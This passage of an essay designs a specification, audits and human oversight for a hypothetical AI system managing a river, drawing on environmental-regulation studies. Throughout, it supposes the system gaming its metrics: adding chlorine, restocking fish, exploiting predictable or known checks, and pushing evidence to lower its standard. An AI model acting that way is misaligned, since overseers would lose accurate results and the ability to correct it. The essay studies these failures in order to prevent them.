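The town can rule out chlorine by requiring living communities close to those of the reference condition, measured with the kinds of scores ecologists already use. A river full of chlorine has no mayflies. The system might respond by buying trout from a hatchery every spring, so the clause should also require fish of several ages, including young that hatched in the river. A small crew can survey the fish at one site in about a day, and a DNA test can detect species the crew missed, but animals that nobody looks for could still disappear.

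The specification needs a separate clause for flow because pollution limits may not cover it. *The Clean Water Act, Water Quality, Water Quantity and Stormwater* concludes that flow isn't a pollutant under the US Clean Water Act, but notes that views differ. American states can protect flow by other means. In 1994 the Supreme Court upheld Washington State's requirement for a minimum flow below a planned dam to protect salmon and steelhead trout. The ruling, reproduced on FindLaw, cites a federal rule that states must protect a river's existing uses and the water quality those uses need.

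A specification needs more than a minimum flow, which a system could meet by sending the same amount of water down the river every day. Rivers need floods to move gravel and clean it of silt, and many fish travel when the water rises. In *How much water does a river need?* (1997), the American ecologist Brian Richter and colleagues proposed keeping 32 flow statistics, such as the timing and length of high flows, within ranges based on the river's natural variation. The town can check these easily with gauges if it has old flow records to compare with, but surveying the gravel takes more work.

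Fish also have to get past the structures that control the flow. Schedule 3 of the *Cardiff Bay Barrage Act 1993* required the builders to keep a channel with a minimum flow open for migratory fish during construction. Cardiff Harbour Authority's *Barrage story* describes the fish pass that salmon now use to climb from the estuary into the bay. The town could test its own pass by fitting 200 salmon with microchips. If detectors record 160 of them above the weir, at least 80% of the tagged fish that tried the pass got through. Fish that arrive late and exhausted may still spawn badly.

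A river might meet all these conditions only because an AI system corrects it every hour. To test whether the river can recover from a disturbance, the town could require the number of invertebrate families to return to 80% of the expected number within 18 months of a major flood or drought. Nobody can schedule that test, and the system might avoid it by holding back every flood. The clause on flow prevents this by requiring some floods. Even so, ten years of records may contain no severe drought, so the river's response to one would remain unknown.

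### Farms and forbidden methods

Closing the farms differs from the other shortcuts because it might really make the river healthier, so no further condition on the water would prevent it. The town objects because it also cares about the farmers, so its specification has to cover them, either with a minimum number of working farms or with a rule that no farm closes without its owner's agreement. The minimum is easier to check, but the system could meet it by replacing six families with six companies. The rule is closer to what the town wants, but it brings back the difficulties of checking consent.

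Laws on water already forbid some methods. The *Federal Water Pollution Control Act* (the Clean Water Act) bars federal agencies from releasing stored water from a reservoir as a substitute for treating waste at its source. The town could similarly forbid its system from poisoning the river, expelling anyone or touching the instruments. But such a list, like Yudkowsky's patches, covers only methods that somebody has thought of.

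The EPA's memo on dilution uses a better kind of rule. Firms normally have to install the best available treatment before the agency will consider dilution, and they must then prove that treatment isn't enough and that dilution won't do more harm. The agency treats exceptions to the treatment requirement as temporary. In the same way, the town could approve a list of ordinary methods, such as repairing pipes and planting trees beside streams, and require the system to get approval before using anything else. This would prevent some of the harm that a side-effect penalty is meant to prevent, without requiring a formula for side effects. But it would also delay good ideas, and a busy council may approve requests it doesn't understand.

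Every condition so far is a limit or a range, so a clean tributary at 95% of oxygen saturation could fall to 61% and still pass. The town therefore also needs a rule against deterioration, as both European and American law have, and a few years of earlier readings to tell real deterioration from the effects of bad weather.

### Auditors whom the polluter doesn't choose

All these clauses depend on trustworthy readings. In 2018, Chinese inspectors in Zhuzhou found a monitoring station's sensors in bottles of drinking water instead of the river (Hou 2018, *Water monitoring results were falsified, inspectors discover*). Inspectors can detect this kind of tampering by looking inside the station, but only if they are willing to find it.

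In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Some auditors reportedly charged as little as $200 to $300 a year, less than the cost of taking the samples, which suggests that they made up some readings. The researchers sent a technical agency to take its own samples at ordinary plants and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, often just below it.

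The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. The agency made unannounced visits to check a fifth of their readings, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants reported more honestly on the plants in this half, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. The plants in this half also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest of them cut the most.

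Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so we don't know how much each one contributed. A town could copy the whole package fairly easily by paying a university from a fund that the system doesn't control, making the assignments at random, and having a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the samples. This would protect the town against an auditor who needs the system's business, but the system could still deceive the auditor.

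### Random times, and no reward for silence

The timing of audits also matters. Many American air monitors run only every third, sixth or twelfth day, and the EPA used to publish the schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found that air in areas with a six-day schedule was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local officials helped create the difference.

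The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on days when monitors that run every third day were off. Of the sites where the air was worse on those days, 18% would go from passing to failing if the difference were counted. The results don't prove cheating at any particular site. The inspectors recommended restricting access to the schedule and regularly comparing the monitors' readings with other measurements, and the agency agreed to both.

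Daily monitors had a gap of about 4%, although they have no scheduled off days for an agency to exploit. They still miss some days, and an agency that expects bad air could switch one off. Federal rules typically let a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and regulators ignore the missing days. The US acid rain programme is stricter. A guest on a podcast from Resources, an environmental economics magazine, explains that if a power plant is missing too much data, the EPA fills in the missing values with the highest recent reading. Plants then gain nothing by losing data, and they report nearly all of it. The town could add the same rule to its specification in one sentence.

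Random visits often miss rare pollution. If the river is over its limit 1% of the time, auditors who sample at 30 random times a year have a 74% chance of missing it, and they would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Continuous probes are better at catching short spills, so the town needs both probes and random visits.

Inspecting more often can make enforcement less effective. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment in Chile, which bans the sale of hake every September while the fish breed. Government inspectors visited randomly chosen markets on different schedules, and researchers sent people posing as shoppers to see whether vendors would still sell them hake. The inspections reduced illegal sales, but predictable visits became less effective over time as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. Frequent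 visits worked less well than occasional ones because they gave vendors more chances to learn how inspectors worked.

The paper's model shows how this can happen. Suppose a vendor makes $20 a day from hake, faces a $100 fine and expects an inspection on 30% of days. Selling openly loses her $10 a day on average, so she stops. After several visits she notices that inspectors seldom look in the coolers, and estimates that hiding fish there would let her avoid a fine in 70% of inspections. Hiding them costs $5 a day. She now expects to make 20 − (100 × 0.3 × 0.3) − 5, or $6 a day, so she starts selling again.

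A capable AI system might find such loopholes by reading the inspectors' manual, so less frequent visits may not help as much against it. The town could vary the methods as well as the dates, by changing laboratories or the sampling depth.

### Indicators the system doesn't see

If the system knows every indicator, it can improve those and neglect the rest of the river. The town could keep some indicators secret, for example by scoring the system on mayflies and trout while a university counts dragonflies and eels. But whenever the council complains about eels, it reveals to the system that someone is counting them.

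Statisticians have the same problem when they test a prediction on data they had set aside. If they keep adjusting the prediction after each test, it gradually comes to fit the reserved data too. In a 2015 paper in *Science*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a remedy called the reusable holdout. Their program compares the results on the visible and reserved data. If the two roughly agree, it reports only the visible result. If they don't, it reports the reserved result with random noise added. They tried this on data with random labels, where no prediction could have a true accuracy above 50%. Ordinary reuse of the reserved data suggested an accuracy of over 60%, while their method correctly gave about 50%.

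The town could do something similar by telling the system only whether the hidden indicators broadly agree with the visible ones. Dwork and colleagues' guarantee covers only a limited number of disagreements, so the town would need new indicators from time to time.

The town wouldn't need to keep its choice of tests secret if it stored samples. It could freeze filters from the river every week and choose at random, a year later, which ones to test and for which species. Nobody could leak the choice during that year because nobody would have made it yet. Sports officials already store athletes' samples for up to ten years. When the International Olympic Committee retested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games with newer methods, it caught more than 100 athletes. But these tests would find damage to the river only after it had happened, so they help mainly against a system that takes later scores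 into account.

Different kinds of evidence should also agree. Turiel and Kaufmann (*Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs for local VS US monitoring stations*, 2021) found statistically significant differences between readings from local air monitors and those at American embassies and consulates in five large Chinese cities. A disagreement gives people a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show which instrument is wrong. If ammonia falls for two years and the mayflies don't return, the ammonia probe may be faulty, or something else may be killing the mayflies.

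Some warning signs of human cheating are less useful for an AI system. In Gujarat, a cluster of readings just under the limit was suspicious, and repeat samples showed higher pollution. But a system told to keep ammonia below 0.6 at the lowest cost would produce many readings of 0.59 without cheating. Repeat samples distinguish the two cases, so the town should keep them out of the system's score.

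### Who sets the conditions and changes them

Someone who sets the reference condition can change the river's score without changing the river, so the town shouldn't leave that choice to the AI system or the company that runs it. For Cardiff Bay, Parliament set the oxygen standard, and the regulator may replace it to suit the water's quality objectives. If the regulator has to set those objectives itself, it must consider both the fish and the permitted uses of the bay, such as recreation. A separate body runs the barrage and must follow the regulator's reasonable directions. The regulator normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, but can give an order orally in an emergency. If the two bodies disagree about what is reasonable, the Secretary of State decides. An AI system in charge of sluices could work under a similar arrangement, provided it can't stop people from carrying out the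 regulator's orders.

The specification also needs a procedure for resolving conflicts between uses. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes that gains in one kind of value should not make up for losses that take another below a critical threshold. The town could set a minimum standard for each concern, such as at least 70% of the expected fish species and no more than a 1% yearly chance of a flood in the high street. It would then compare only the plans that meet every standard.

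| Plan | Fish species, share of expected | Yearly chance of flood | Farmland lost, hectares | Riverside path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 65% | 2% | 0 | open |
| Raise the banks | 60% | 0.5% | 5 | open |
| Remove the weir | 75% | 1% | 10 | open |
| Let the meadows flood | 85% | 0.8% | 60 | closed in winter |

A weighted total might favour raising the banks, because safety could outweigh the lost fish. The minimums exclude that plan and leave the last two. Measurement can't settle how many hectares of farmland a winter footpath is worth, so the council has to choose after hearing from the farmers and walkers. The Water Framework Directive calls for public involvement before officials make final decisions. The town should also let outside engineers add plans to the table, or the system could decide the outcome through its choice of which plans to include.

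Sometimes no plan will meet every minimum. The directive allows weaker objectives where good status is unfeasible or unreasonably expensive, and exemptions for events such as exceptional floods. It calls for weaker objectives to be based on "appropriate, evident and transparent criteria" and for all practicable steps to prevent further damage. Without a similar provision, a specification gives an AI system no guidance on what to give up when it can't meet every minimum.

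The conditions will need changing. In Cardiff, people have begun to question the oxygen standard after about 20 years. The Cardiff Bay Advisory Committee's *Cardiff Bay Minutes* (2022) report that some aerators may be unnecessary and that in hot weather the system only moves around oxygen already in the water. Later minutes report that a PhD student would study whether the authority could reduce the aeration. The regulator would have to approve the work, and any change to the standard would need scientific support.

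This separation matters because whoever runs the equipment usually saves money if the standard falls. An AI system could save money the same way, and could supply very persuasive evidence for lowering the standard. The town should base revisions on data that the system did not collect, and calculate both the old and the new score for several years to show what the change did. The town also needs a way to act between reviews. Pérez-Ortiz suggests deciding in advance which warning signs will lead people to modify an AI system or return to an earlier arrangement. For example, if hidden indicators drop by a fifth, the old keeper could take back control of the sluices until someone finds the cause.

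### The clauses together

The table marks each clause as a physical condition, a rule about the system's methods or scoring, or a procedure for people.

| Clause | Kind | Failure it prevents | How people check it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and bacterial limits apply throughout the river | condition | cleaning only the stations | probes and samples at random places | short spills between samples |
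| Total pollution stays below a limit, and clean stretches don't get worse | condition | dilution, and decline to the limit | flow meters, probes and old records | substances that nobody tests for |
| Other rivers and habitats don't get worse | condition | piping sewage to the next valley | mass balance and neighbours' readings | distant harm, such as pollution from imported feed |
| The conditions hold for at least 20 years | condition | storing up harm | long records and samples of mud | harm that takes longer |
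| Native communities stay near the expected state and breed | condition | sterilising the river, and restocking it | surveys, ages of fish and DNA | losses among species that nobody surveys |
| Flow, gravel and fish passage stay within seasonal ranges | condition | a steady flow, or a concrete channel | gauges, bed surveys and tagged fish | harmful combinations of permitted flows |
| Life recovers within a set time after floods and droughts | condition | a river that depends on constant correction | surveys before and after real events | disasters that haven't happened yet |
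| The system uses approved methods, and no farm closes without its owner's agreement | rule | poisoning, expulsions and tampering | inspections, logs and interviews | misuse of approved methods, and subtle pressure |
| The score gives no credit beyond a range | rule | extreme plans | reading the scoring code | extreme plans that land inside the range |
| Independent auditors are paid centrally and checked by others | procedure | false readings | repeat samples | deception that fools both teams |
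| Checks are unpredictable, and missing data count against the system | procedure | good behaviour on known days | records of visits and gaps | rare events |
| Some indicators stay hidden, and several kinds of evidence must agree | procedure | improving only what the score includes | stored samples and outside surveys | harm that affects none of them |
| People set the reference condition and choose between uses | procedure | a convenient baseline, or hidden trade-offs | published reasons and appeals | bad or manipulated choices |
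| People review the conditions on fixed dates and after warning signs | procedure | outdated limits, and quiet weakening | old and new scores side by side | harm that happens before anyone reacts |

The seven conditions describe the river and its surroundings, although several contain a number that people chose. An engineer could write most of them in temporal logic. Nobody could check the rules from the river's state alone. The procedures mostly govern the town itself. They should stay outside the system's objective, because a system rewarded for agreement between auditors might choose auditors who are likely to agree.

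### Whether a longer list only moves the failure

One objection is that the system will find the next gap in the specification, as people often do. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite research from Ecuador in which firms responded to better checks on their revenue by claiming higher costs, and so paid the same tax. They also cite a study in which intensive policing moved crime to nearby areas and did not reduce violent crime overall.

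A rough set of prices shows when the objection is right. Suppose the town's system picks the cheapest plan that satisfies the specification, and these are the plans it can find:

| Plan | Cost | Clause that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the water only at the stations | £0.1 million | limits throughout the river |
| Add chlorine to the whole river | £0.4 million | living communities |
| Bring in water from the next valley | £1 million | total pollution |
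| Pipe the sewage to the next valley | £3 million | effects on other rivers |
| Close the farms | £4 million | owners' agreement |
| Repair the sewage works and fence off streams | £6 million | none |

If the town adds the clauses in this order, each of the first four only replaces one bad plan with another. The specification is then much longer, but the town still loses its farms. The fifth clause makes a proper repair the cheapest plan left. The list only has to block shortcuts that cost less than a proper repair.

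The evidence from Gujarat also counts against the strongest version of the objection, since better audits led plants to pollute less, not just to cheat differently. But the researchers surveyed pollution at the plants, so they could have missed waste that firms moved elsewhere. In Chile, some vendors hid their fish, but total illegal sales still fell.

A more capable system makes the specification harder to write, because it can find shortcuts whose cost nobody has estimated and make known ones cheaper. Extra clauses can also raise the cost of honest work. If the fish pass adds £1 million to the repair, a shortcut that costs £6.5 million becomes worth taking. Each extra test also adds a chance of a false alarm, as it does when officials rate a river by its worst element. A system punished for every alarm has a reason to influence the test results instead of improving the river, so the town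 should repeat a failed test before it reacts.

Pérez-Ortiz accepts that metrics for problems like this "will always be reductionist". The procedures help with what the metrics omit, because they don't require anyone to guess the next shortcut. An auditor who finds dead eels can report them even if no clause mentions eels, and the council can take back control of the sluices while it works out what happened. That may be soon enough to stop a leaking pipe, but it would be too late to save the river's last freshwater pearl mussels. The town therefore has to decide which losses it could never reverse and keep the system well away from them from the start.
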